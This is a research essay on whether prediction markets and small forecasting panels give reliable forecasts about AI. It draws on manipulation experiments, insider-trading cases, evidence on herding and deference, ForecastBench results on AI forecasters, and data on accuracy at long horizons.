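Pushing a price from 50% to 75% moves it five times as far as pushing it to 55%, but a trader who reverses the larger push earns about 31 times as much. Large pushes therefore attract traders who correct them, while a small push may not be worth anyone's time.

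The returns in the last column are for the whole life of the contract, however long. If money in the bank earns 4% a year, undoing the push to 55% earns 5.3%, or about 16 months' interest, and undoing the push to 15% earns 2.6%, or less than eight months' interest. On a question that resolves in 2040, a trader who is sure that 15% should be 10% would do better to leave the money in the bank, unless the price is likely to fall soon enough for them to sell early.

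Polymarket and Kalshi use order books, where the cost of moving the price depends on which offers are open. That cost can be just as small, as with the Anthropic contract Scott Alexander quoted.

### Why manipulation failed in busy markets

Defenders of prediction markets argue that other traders profit from a manipulator. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader wants the price to be near some target and the others don't know what the target is. In the model, the average target has no effect on prices, roughly because traders who expect somebody to push the price up by five points allow for those five points. More uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it makes informed trading more profitable and so gives people more reason to become informed.

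The model depends on people who could become informed and would find it worthwhile to do so. A market with four traders, a $20 pool and a 2040 resolution date may have no such people.

Laboratory results conflict. According to *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006), Hanson, Oprea and Porter ran experimental markets with manipulators and found that the manipulators couldn't reduce the predictive value of prices. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) presents laboratory evidence that markets aren't robust to manipulation. Porter worked on both studies, so the disagreement probably doesn't come only from rival groups of researchers. We also can't learn much about people who have followed AI for years from student volunteers who trade on artificial events for an hour or two.

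Colin Camerer tested this at the racetrack by placing large bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelling them about 12 minutes later, before the race. Those horses ended up with almost the same odds as similar horses he had not bet on, and the effect of his bets seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes. But as Rasooly and Rozzi point out, racegoers have seen many similar races and probably agree roughly on what the odds should be. People who bet on the arrival of AGI have no such shared benchmark.

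Rhode and Strumpf studied real and alleged manipulation in three election markets. In the most dramatic case, on TradeSports on 15 October 2004, a single investor's sales drove the contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Three minutes after the selling ended, the overall price change was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier attack, in September, caused a 13-point drop, and the price took about 45 minutes to recover.

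The October attack may still have achieved its purpose. It involved about $20,000 and got coverage in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. A manipulator who wants publicity needs the false price to last only until somebody quotes it, and a blogger who quotes a thin AI market may check the price only once.

The second market was in New York, where party officials bet openly on elections between 1880 and 1944. Rhode and Strumpf searched the newspapers and found 46 accusations of foul play. In 19 of them, someone had supposedly bet to push the odds away from their proper level. The others were about sham bets between friends, or offers that the bettor withdrew as soon as anyone accepted. In presidential races, the alleged Democratic manipulations coincided with a jump of about 12 points, most of which disappeared within a few days.

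The results were less reassuring for smaller markets. Rhode and Strumpf added races for governor and mayor, where people bet less than 40% as much as on presidential races. With these included, the price was still above its earlier range five days after an alleged Democratic manipulation, which they took as a sign that manipulation lasted longer in local races. The evidence is weak, because a newspaper accusation doesn't prove manipulation and real news may have moved some of the prices.

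To remove that doubt, one of the two economists manipulated a market himself. Eleven times in 2000, he traded the Iowa Electronic Markets' contracts on the presidential election, choosing which party to back by a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index. He traded late in the evening, when few people were likely to be watching. He bet $3,116 in total, about 2% of all the money traded. The price of the contracts he bought rose by an average of 4% in the first half hour. Half of that rise was gone within two hours and all of it within twelve.

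The Iowa site had two linked markets, one on who would win the popular vote and one on the candidates' vote shares. When a single trader bet in both at once, the effect on prices lasted about a day. Rhode and Strumpf had expected this, because someone with inside information would probably bet in both markets, which gave other traders more reason to take the price changes seriously.

About 1,000 people were active in the Iowa markets, and Rhode and Strumpf stress that all three of their cases were large, busy markets whose traders held diverse opinions. All three also resolved within months. These cases are good evidence that a manipulator can't hold a false price for long against hundreds of attentive opponents, but they don't show whether one could do so against only five.

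### A field experiment on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi tested much smaller markets. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned each of 817 Manifold markets to one of three groups. In the first group they bought "yes" until the price rose by 5 points, in the second they bought "no" until it fell by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing. They then recorded every price hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days. The average market had 27 traders when the researchers bet, and 103 of the markets were about AI.

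Each push cost at most about $2. The experiment excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play money to move, and 100 units could be converted into a $1 charitable donation.

One group went up by 5 points and the other went down by 5, so the initial gap between them was 10 points. That gap would have closed if other traders had completely undone the pushes.

| Time since the bet | Gap between the groups | Reversion |
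|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | – |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

*Reversion* is the share of the artificial change that later trades undid. The 60-day figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about 3 to 8 points. It also includes 46 markets that had already resolved, where the price depends on the outcome, not on anyone's bet. In the other 771 markets, the gap was 5.9 points.

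Markets with more traders recovered faster. In the week after the bet, reversion was 17% in markets with fewer traders than the median and 33% in the rest. In the top quarter, which averaged 56 traders, it was 37%. Recent trading mattered more than the number of traders. Reversion was 51% if anyone had traded in the 24 hours before the bet and 19% if no one had. So a market with forty past traders but no current ones may be easier to manipulate than one that twelve people check every day.

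Manipulated prices also seem to revert more when traders can check a separate forecast. Reversion was 47% in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus and 23% in the others. But only about 9% of the markets had a Metaculus counterpart, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the counterpart had no effect. Questions that appear on Metaculus may also attract more careful traders. Still, the result makes sense, because a trader who can look up a separate forecast has less reason to treat the manipulated price as information.

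Rasooly and Rozzi's computer simulations suggest why correction stops partway. Eleven traders, with probability estimates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, reversed about 40% of a push to the price. They had limited money and disliked risk, so they bet only part of it against the false price. Sixty-one traders had more money between them and reversed 82%. When traders adopted the market price as their own estimate, a form of herding, they reversed none of the push.

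Disagreement also weakened the correction. The eleven simulated traders undid 40% of the push when their beliefs were widely spread, but 52% when they all believed the right price was 50%. Forecasts of AI catastrophe range from almost 0% to more than 90%, so markets on it are closer to the first case.

A follow-up tested whether real money would make prices harder to manipulate. From December 2024 to February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed 110 Manifold markets up or down by 4 points, using a currency that traders could exchange for dollars. The average trade cost about $16 and the largest $175. After six days, the gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down had fallen from 8 points to 4.6, a reversion of 42%. Prices seemed to revert faster than with play money, but these markets were also busier. Among markets with a trade in the previous day, reversion was 43% with real money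 and 51% with play money.

The main experiment left out the markets that matter most for AI forecasts. It excluded markets with fewer than ten traders, because Rasooly and Rozzi thought these were less likely to influence anyone. It also excluded markets that would resolve after the end of 2025, so its 103 AI markets were about events at most two years away. Rasooly and Rozzi suspected that very long markets, such as those resolving in 2030, might be relatively easy to manipulate. The follow-up had no minimum number of traders and accepted questions resolving up to the end of 2026, but it lasted a week and reported one combined result for all 110 markets.

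Both experiments also used one small push per market. Rasooly and Rozzi think a determined manipulator could do better by betting repeatedly and varying the amounts. They expect very large pushes to work less well because other traders wouldn't believe them. Consistent with that, Scott Alexander informally tested a Manifold market by using play money worth about $2 to move it from 4% to 95%, and it was back at 4% within forty minutes.

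The harm from a lasting push depends on where the price started. In the markets with fewer traders, about 4 points of a 5-point push remained after a week. A reader who sees 54% instead of 50% is hardly misled, but one who sees 6% instead of 2% may think a catastrophe is three times as likely as informed traders believe.

Suspicion of manipulation can also do harm by itself. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) had people play managers who made decisions using market prices. The managers made too little use of the information in the price when manipulators were present, and they also made worse decisions when they suspected manipulation but there was none. A reader who ignores every thin market because it might have been manipulated could make the same mistake.

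### Insiders who trade on AI companies

Other traders can find it impossible to tell an insider from a manipulator, since both may arrive suddenly with a lot of money. A manipulator wants a false price and expects to lose money getting it. An insider profits by betting on what will happen, so their trades normally push the price towards the truth, however unfair they are to the people who lose.

In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using confidential data to bet on Polymarket. He risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million, according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). These are allegations, and the markets were about Google's search rankings, not AI. OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) reports that one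 of the alleged bets was on a singer becoming the most-searched person of 2025, when most traders put the probability near zero. If the allegation is true, he was right against the crowd because he had seen Google's confidential data.

In a similar case involving markets closer to AI progress, OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential company information on prediction markets, according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company didn't disclose which bets the employee had made. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* adds that analysts had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Thirteen of the accounts were new and staked $309,486 before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT browser, according to Particle.news'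 *OpenAI Fires an Employee Over Use of Confidential Data on Prediction Markets*. The timing of these bets doesn't prove that the account owners were insiders.

Sums like these can dominate an AI market. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, which covers the company's value at its stock-market debut, had $319,365 in total trades, slightly more than those thirteen accounts had staked. The least-traded price range had $12,323. A few employees or bankers who knew the likely valuation could set the price on their own, and the forecast might be excellent even with almost no participants.

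This is the best case for the selection view, but it applies only to things somebody already knows. An OpenAI employee may know next month's release date or whether the company plans to announce AGI this year, but nobody has confidential data on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Insiders can therefore give short-term AI markets a good record without making long-term ones more reliable.

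Manipulators can also exploit other traders' interest in following insiders. The Iowa trades with the longest-lasting effect on prices were the ones that looked most like an insider's. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) identified 152 suspicious accounts in Polymarket's military markets and warns that if speculators can spot insiders' bets and act on them in real time, foreign armies can too. If traders in AI markets copy any new account that makes a large, confident bet, a manipulator can open one and have them help move the price.

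Some insiders can also decide the outcome. The US regulator of these contracts accused the former congressman George Santos of manipulative trading in a market on the State of the Union address. The law firm Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* explains that an aide who had traded on the same secret, that Santos had cancelled his flight, could have been charged with insider trading instead. The same distinction applies to contracts on whether OpenAI will announce AGI. An employee who hears about the announcement early is like the aide, while an executive who can choose the date is closer to Santos and could bet on "yes" and then make it happen.

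Platforms have started to restrict insider trading. Washenko (2026) reported in June, in *Kalshi will require employment info for some bets as an insider trading*, that Kalshi will ask for employment information before some bets. If the rule works, outsiders will lose less money to insiders, but prices may become less accurate in the weeks before a company's announcement.

### When the dispute is about the wording

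A price can also mislead without manipulation, because traders misread the contract or doubt how the organiser will resolve it. The Iowa market on the 2000 election had about a thousand active traders and paid out on the popular vote, a result that anybody could look up. On election night, the television networks declared that Bush had won the Electoral College, and the price of the Bush contract rose to almost a dollar, although he was losing the popular vote. According to Rhode and Strumpf, there was soon little doubt about how the contract should pay out, yet prices were the exact opposite of what they should have been. Traders corrected them gradually and did not get them right until the day after the election.

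Whether OpenAI has achieved AGI is much more open to argument than a vote count. On Manifold, the person who creates a market usually also decides how it resolves, so traders have to predict that person's judgement as well as the event. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by some date, and if it doesn't, there is a 5% chance that the creator will count a borderline system anyway. The contract is then worth 14.5%, so informed traders won't push the price down to 10%. The price can overstate the chance of AGI in this way until resolution, even if nobody could manipulate the market.

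### Testing long-dated AI markets

An experiment to measure how long a false price lasts on long-range AI questions would need markets that resolve in 2030, 2040 or later, including many with one to nine active traders. The organisers would randomly assign markets to have their prices pushed up or down by 2, 5, 15 or 30 points, or to be left alone as controls. They would push some prices only once and others again whenever they came back. They would follow the prices for at least a year.

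The experiment could also test whether an independent forecast of the same event protects a market. The organisers would post a link to such a forecast in half of the markets, chosen at random. If prices reverted faster in that half, the reason would be the link rather than the kind of trader that Metaculus questions attract.

News also moves prices, so a small push is hard to detect after a year. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, the standard error of the gap was about 1.4 points by day 60. If it kept growing with the square root of time, it would be about 3.3 points after a year. Detecting a remaining gap of 5 points with 80% probability would then take roughly 1,900 manipulated markets, and the experiment used 556. There may not be that many suitable AI markets. Detecting pushes of 15 points would take far fewer, because even if traders undid half of the pushes, a 15-point gap would remain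 in the other markets. But traders may recognise such large pushes more easily.

If most small price changes made by one trader lasted a year in markets with fewer than ten active traders, people who discount those prices would be right to treat them as one person's opinion. If the few other traders reliably reversed such changes within days, the low cost of moving a price would matter much less than critics fear.

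## Whether the forecasters' judgements are independent

In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders who adopted the market price as their own estimate did nothing to reverse a manipulator's effect on the price. An early mistake can persist in a pool of forecasters in the same way, even without a manipulator, if later forecasters base their forecasts on earlier ones. Forecasters of AI risk influence one another, though the evidence points more to shared sources and backgrounds than to people copying the displayed number. There is still no good measurement of how closely their errors on AI questions are correlated.

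*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) recounts the psychologist Philip Tetlock's example of ten advisers who each tell President Obama that an attack on Osama bin Laden has a 70% chance of success. If all ten rely on the same information, hearing from ten is no better than hearing from one, and Obama should stay at 70%. If they have different evidence, he should go higher, which is the argument for extremising. In the extreme case, where he starts at 50% and each adviser's evidence is completely separate, each answer multiplies the odds by 70/30, and ten of them bring the probability to 99.98%.

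Forecasts can be correlated because people herd towards the number on the screen, defer to someone they think knows more, or have all read the same arguments. An organiser can prevent herding by hiding the number, but that doesn't remove the influence of a famous report that everybody read last year.

### Copying the number on the screen

A Metaculus user who always copied the site's current aggregate forecast could expect a very good score, because the aggregate has ranked in the top ten of the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016.

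The researcher who compared 626 Metaculus questions by number of forecasters also looked for signs of herding. If later forecasters mostly copied the median, the range containing the middle half of forecasts would narrow as more people joined. It was 22 percentage points wide with four forecasters and 21 with 32. The direction of one change in the aggregate also didn't predict the direction of the next. If many forecasters had been anchored to the old number, news would probably have moved the aggregate in several small steps in the same direction.

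The test would detect copying that increases as the crowd grows. Its result also makes it unlikely that most people copy, because the middle half of the forecasts would then have almost no width. But the test would miss copying by a minority whose share stays constant. If a quarter of forecasters entered the exact median at every stage, and the others' forecasts followed a bell curve, the middle half would be about 36% narrower than without the copiers, but just as wide with 32 people as with four. Some forecasters probably do copy. A commenter on the analysis found that Metaculus users like to forecast multiples of five, and also the current median, even when it isn't a multiple of five.

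### What happens when people see each other's answers

In a 2011 laboratory experiment, 144 people answered factual questions and could revise their answers after seeing other people's. The answers moved closer together and people became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that a crowd can seem to agree after such an exchange and still be far from the truth.

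Seeing others' answers doesn't always make a group's estimate worse. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments in which 2,885 people made numerical estimates, and some of them exchanged views and revised their answers. Groups did better with equal influence when the first estimates were roughly symmetrical, but with unequal influence when most estimates were low and a few were enormous. A few enormous guesses can dominate a plain average, and the most influential person is unlikely to have made one of them. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can have this lopsided shape, with most answers in the next few decades and a few of them centuries away. But publishing the median already limits the effect of extreme answers, so discussion has less to correct.

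The most useful experiment took place on Estimize, a website where analysts, students and others forecast companies' quarterly earnings. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that users who looked at other people's forecasts first were more accurate individually but made the site's average forecast less accurate. For example, suppose the right answer is 100 and two people would independently say 80 and 120, which average 100. If the second person sees the 80 and compromises on 100, their error disappears, but the average falls to 90.

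Users who choose to look at others' forecasts may differ from those who don't, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, the site hid the average and the individual forecasts from randomly chosen users. Da and Huang matched each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by a user who could see them. In 62 of 103 earnings announcements, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the matched ones. A fair coin tossed 103 times would land heads at least 62 times about 2% of the time, though the paper reports a much smaller probability. Forecasts by users who could see the others were about 11% less spread out.

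In the pilot, which covered 13 companies, blind users could revise their forecasts once the site showed them the others. Individual forecasts were more accurate after revision for ten of the companies. But the average of the original forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two, and equally accurate for one. Some of these differences were tiny. For Apple, the original average was off by 7.44 cents a share and the revised average by 7.45 cents.

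Estimize hid other people's forecasts from all its users from November 2015. Da and Huang compared how often the site's average beat Wall Street's before and after:

| Forecasts in the site's average | Beat Wall Street before | Beat Wall Street after |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 54.9% | 64.2% |
| 11–30 | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| More than 30 | 62.4% | 66.7% |

Small groups improved the most after the numbers were hidden. Groups of up to ten then beat Wall Street slightly more often than groups of more than thirty had before the change. The groups covered different companies, and other things may have changed in the meantime, but the pattern is encouraging for small panels whose members forecast separately.

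A few users had an outsized effect on Estimize's average forecasts. When the users whose pages others viewed most gave a forecast above the current average, the final average tended to rise, although those users were no more accurate than the rest. In Mendoza College of Business' *Following the crowd*, Da describes the extreme case, in which everyone copies an influential user and the group's forecast becomes that person's. Da and Huang also saw hints of the opposite on some announcements with fewer than 15 contributors, where forecasts varied more among people who could see the others' forecasts, perhaps because they wanted to stand out.

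Hiding the consensus forecast helps when people have information of their own that they would otherwise ignore. An Estimize user, for example, might work for the company whose earnings they are forecasting, or buy its products. Much of the evidence about AGI in 2040 is public, so herding on that question may not suppress as much useful information.

Metaculus hides its aggregate forecast for a while after a question opens, and often scores people on the forecasts they have when it reveals the aggregate. It has also considered a leaderboard that would count only forecasts made before then. But on a question that stays open for decades, almost everyone forecasts after the aggregate is visible, and the newest forecasts get the most weight. A market can't hide its price, because people need to see it to trade.

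### Following the same few people

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most people who quote a date for advanced AI haven't worked it out themselves. They may treat each other's dates as separate evidence when all the dates come from the same ten or so people. The post invited readers to take a survey about whose dates they rely on.

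*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of that forum and LessWrong named up to three people or sources whose timelines they deferred to most. The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and "myself", each at least twice as common as any of the rest. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Respondents named each of these four at least roughly twice as often as anyone lower on the list. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order only slightly.

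Some of these people also rely on similar assumptions. Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report on AI timelines in one cluster, Yudkowsky and his institute in a second, and Kokotajlo in a third. By that grouping, the five most-named people represent only three outlooks.

Suppose twenty people forecast, but twelve of them repeat the forecasts of three well-known people, four copying each. The other eight make their own forecasts. If the eleven original forecasts are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the average of all twenty is about as precise as an average of seven independent forecasts. (The general rule is to divide 1 by the sum of the squared weights, here three weights of 4/20 and eight of 1/20.) It would have been better to replace the twelve with the three well-known people, which would give eleven independent forecasts.

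The survey can't show how common such copying is among forecasters on Metaculus or a selected panel. Anyone on the two forums could respond, and Clarke suspected that people with their own views were more eager to, because having independent views seems impressive. Clarke also thought that some of the people named less often defer to the better-known ones, which would make the survey understate deference. One commenter admitted they might have claimed an independent view too eagerly, when much of it came from spending time with people who held similar beliefs. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced the commenter's view a lot, even when they thought it was their own.

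The survey's respondents gave Metaculus less weight than Clarke had expected, so hiding its aggregate would have done little to reduce the deference they described.

People who defer to others can still report what they would think on their own. A commenter on *Broad timelines* usually gives probabilities closer to their own view "to avoid deference cascades", but after talking to so many people finds it hard to separate that view from the one they reach by deferring. A panel could ask each member for an independent forecast and one that takes other people's views into account, then pool only the independent ones. Each person's second forecast may well be more accurate than their first, just as the Estimize users who looked at other forecasts were individually more accurate.

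### Reading the same arguments

It can be hard to tell whether somebody has deferred or been persuaded. One commenter on the post about deference warned that people who hear "AI is N years away" along with technical reasons may think they are weighing the reasons when they are trusting the speaker. The speaker may also leave out the counterarguments. The post's author replied that accepting an argument because it convinces you isn't deference. Either way, everyone convinced by a wrong argument makes the same mistake.

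*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a small example from Harvard. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% gave a higher estimate of the risk after the event and nobody gave a lower one. This group was probably very small, because the reported likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 is what you would get by comparing nine upward shifts and no downward ones with a coin flip. The few self-described experts who changed their minds all became less worried. Confidence rose across the whole audience, including among people whose estimates stayed the same. If twenty newcomers went from such an event to a forecasting site, their forecasts would look independent but would partly reflect the same discussion.

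Samotsvety tried to measure the effect of its members' backgrounds in September 2022. The team had added some strong forecasters through social connections, and so had more people from effective altruism than it otherwise would have. Alongside its main results, it published separate ones for the five members who hadn't been heavily involved in that movement before they joined:

| Question | All 11 | The 5 without close earlier ties |
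|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% |

The five were less worried about AI, but not because they doubted it would arrive this century. If the 14% is close to the average of all five on the log-odds scale, the other six must have averaged around 40% on the takeover question. A random split of the eleven answers into five and six might produce a gap this large about 20% of the time, because the answers varied so widely.

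The five also weren't independent of the rest. They had discussed Carlsmith's report with the others, and several had become more involved in effective altruism since joining. We therefore can't infer from the 14% what five outsiders would have said. But reading the same report doesn't seem to lead everyone to the same answer. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave much lower forecasts, even allowing for their narrower question.

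### When discussion fails to bring people together

Long discussions in the 2022 tournament hardly brought opposing groups together, which suggests that the forecasters did not easily adopt each other's numbers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. After revising their forecasts, they saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise again. The tournament's report, *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), describes "minimal convergence of beliefs", with the largest disagreement about AI.

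The eight-week project with sceptics and concerned experts in 2023 did little better. The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth, from about 25 to 20 percentage points, but by only 8% on the log-odds scale. Persuasion didn't account for all of this change. Rosenberg and colleagues report that six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

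These results are strong evidence against the idea that forecasters follow whatever number they see, but they don't show that the people within each group are independent. In the tournament, participants talked to others of their own type before they saw the other groups' forecasts, so each side could have settled on a shared view first. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that, for both groups, one of the most informative things to learn would be whether their own peers had changed their minds about AI risk by 2030. They thought the more likely reason was that a trusted colleague's change of mind would be a sign of new evidence, rather than that people want to conform.

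The lasting gap between the groups suggests that errors are correlated within them. The sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%, which can't both be close to the best forecast that today's evidence allows. At least one group must be far off, with most of its members wrong in the same direction.

### Whether AI forecasters add anything to the price

AI systems can now produce hundreds of forecasts cheaply, which would make small pools much larger if each forecast added information of its own. The main evidence on whether they do comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and for these, entrants see the market price or crowd forecast from ten days before their answers are due.

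In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI had overtaken the superforecasters' median on the market questions. The Institute cautioned that the results were more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead, and that its human forecasts dated from 2024.

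Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone in that single round and hardly updated their forecasts. It also argued that nobody had checked whether the best systems make their own forecasts or just repackage market prices. The company had already raised the point about market prices in April in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, which quotes the benchmark's managers on an older model, GPT-4.5. That model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw and exactly matched them on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

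*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market. Of these, 442 were clearly less accurate than the price on the day the forecasts were due, and none was clearly more accurate after correcting for the number of comparisons. This standard is slightly unfair because the entrants had seen only an older price. But 75% of the entries on the public leaderboard also did no better than submitting that older price would have. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to clearly beating the market.

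The benchmark's organisers also run their own models on the same questions, with and without the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and higher is better, the models scored about 52 without the price and 68 with it. Copying the price would have scored 71, so the models' adjustments made the forecasts slightly worse. The models apparently had very little information that wasn't already in the price.

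*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) tests whether forecasts add new information or copy the market price. It predicts outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and the forecast together, and measures the improvement. Across 25 rounds, adding an AI model's forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1% of its value (from 50% to 50.05%, say), with no upward trend from 2024 to 2026. For superforecasters, the improvement was about 9%, but that figure comes from one round with 23 people and 56 questions. Systems that do their own research did modestly better than plain models, though the paper, written by people who build forecasting systems, calls that result fragile.

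Dominus points out that an AI forecast close to the market price isn't proof of copying, since a system that researches a question well should end up near an accurate price. Superforecasters saw the prices too, and some of their written explanations refer to them. In a Metaculus tournament in early 2026, the bots couldn't see the forecasts of the ten professionals they competed against. The team of the ten best bots still gave the actual outcome only about 1% less probability on average than the professionals did, a difference well within the range of chance. A year earlier, the gap had been about 18%. The best bots are therefore doing more than copying their human opponents, although they could still have found market prices for similar events online.

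Bots can also share errors. In the same tournament, combining up to about ten of the best bots worked well, but adding more made the result worse. Some builders choose models partly for their differences. One added Grok to a group of other models because its errors were less correlated with theirs, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). The same review describes a bot whose prompt Metaculus tuned to match its crowd's forecasts. The tuned bot did worse on new questions than the untuned one, scoring 2.76 points per question against 4.71.

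All these questions resolve soon, and many have busy markets, but the crowd forecast on a question about life after AGI might come from only 28 people. If a bot sees that forecast and gives nearly the same answer, it hasn't independently confirmed it, and counting the bot as a 29th forecaster adds almost no information. Forecasters who consult the same chatbot could create a similar problem, even if the chatbot makes each of them more accurate.

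### Measuring shared error on AI questions

To measure the correlation, researchers need AI questions that have resolved, with each person's dated forecast on every question. Rearranging the formula for the effective number of forecasters gives a simple estimate. If n people have an average squared error of s², and the squared error of their mean forecast averages V, then

r = (nV/s² − 1)/(n − 1)

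If ten people are typically off by 20 points each and their mean is typically off by 12, r is (3.6 − 1)/9, or about 0.29.

On yes-or-no questions, correlations between forecasters' errors make their judgements look less independent than they are. If everyone correctly gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they all miss by 70 points because of the same bad luck. Comparing the correlations of different pairs of forecasters avoids much of this problem, because luck affects every pair on the same questions. If the errors of two people who both follow Cotra are more strongly correlated than those of two people who don't share a source, that suggests deference or shared arguments.

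Organisers would therefore have to record more than the forecasts. They could measure herding directly by showing the crowd number to a random half of participants. Before showing anyone the questions, they could also ask each participant which other people's forecasts they rely on and which main reports they have read. For a pair of forecasters with a true correlation of 0.3, a hundred unrelated questions would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.09, which is just enough to distinguish 0.3 from 0.5. A panel of ten is equivalent to 2.7 independent forecasters at a correlation of 0.3, but only 1.8 at 0.5. Questions about AI are usually related, so several hundred might be necessary.

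Much of the data on AI systems already exists, because ForecastBench publishes their individual forecasts. Metaculus shares data with researchers on request. Small panels would have to release each member's forecasts, under pseudonyms if necessary, not just an aggregate and a range.

It will be decades before anyone can compare the errors in forecasts about 2100. A panel could still publish how each member's forecast changes after the same major event, such as the release of a much better model. If all eleven forecasts change by nearly the same amount every time, the members are probably interpreting the news in the same way, and a mistake in that interpretation would affect all eleven forecasts.

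## Whether accuracy on short-term questions carries over to long-term AI questions

Nobody can yet score a forecast about AI in 2100, so people usually justify trusting a small panel by its members' records on questions that resolved within a year or so. Those records are weak evidence that the members' long-term AI forecasts are accurate. Accuracy tends to fall as the horizon lengthens, although experts still predicted well 25 years ahead on at least one subject. In the one large tournament that allows a comparison, people with good short-term records had similar views on long-term AI risk to people with poor records.

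### Accuracy from months to years ahead

Five years before resolution, Metaculus's ordinary aggregate did worse than answering 50% to every question, but that result comes from only eight questions. The table gives Brier scores from about 2023 for that aggregate and for Metaculus's other aggregate, which gives better forecasters more weight.

| Time before resolution | All questions | Ordinary aggregate | Weighted aggregate | AI questions | Ordinary aggregate | Weighted aggregate |
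|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0 | – | – |

With only eight questions, a single event that was forecast at 80% and didn't happen could account for about half of the difference between the three-year and five-year scores.

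Scores at three years look slightly better than at one year, probably because questions that stay open for a long time resolve "yes" a little less often, which makes a good score easier to get.

On AI questions, the ordinary aggregate was hardly more accurate than a forecast of 50% six months ahead, and no more accurate than that a year ahead. The weighted aggregate did much better, but the three-year figures come from a single question, on which the ordinary aggregate was off by 54 points and the weighted one by 8.

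A fairer comparison uses forecasts made at different times on the same question. The pseudonymous niplav did this in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, using about 90,000 data points from Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record predictions. On both sites, forecasts on a given question got more accurate as resolution approached. Across questions, how long a question ran had no clear relationship to how accurate its forecasts were. niplav's estimates of how far ahead forecasts become no better than guessing ranged from less than a day to more than 10²¹ years, depending on the method, so the data can't settle that question.

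Charles Dillon's 2021 analysis for Rethink Priorities used the same two sites to study calibration. Metaculus's aggregate was well calibrated less than a year ahead, but beyond a year, events happened less often than it predicted. PredictionBook's users made the same mistake, and it seemed to get worse as the horizon lengthened. Dillon fitted a simple correction to half of the data. For forecasts more than five years ahead, it lowers 70% to 49% and 30% to 15%. Dillon meant the correction as a rough guide to the direction of the error, not as a formula to apply.

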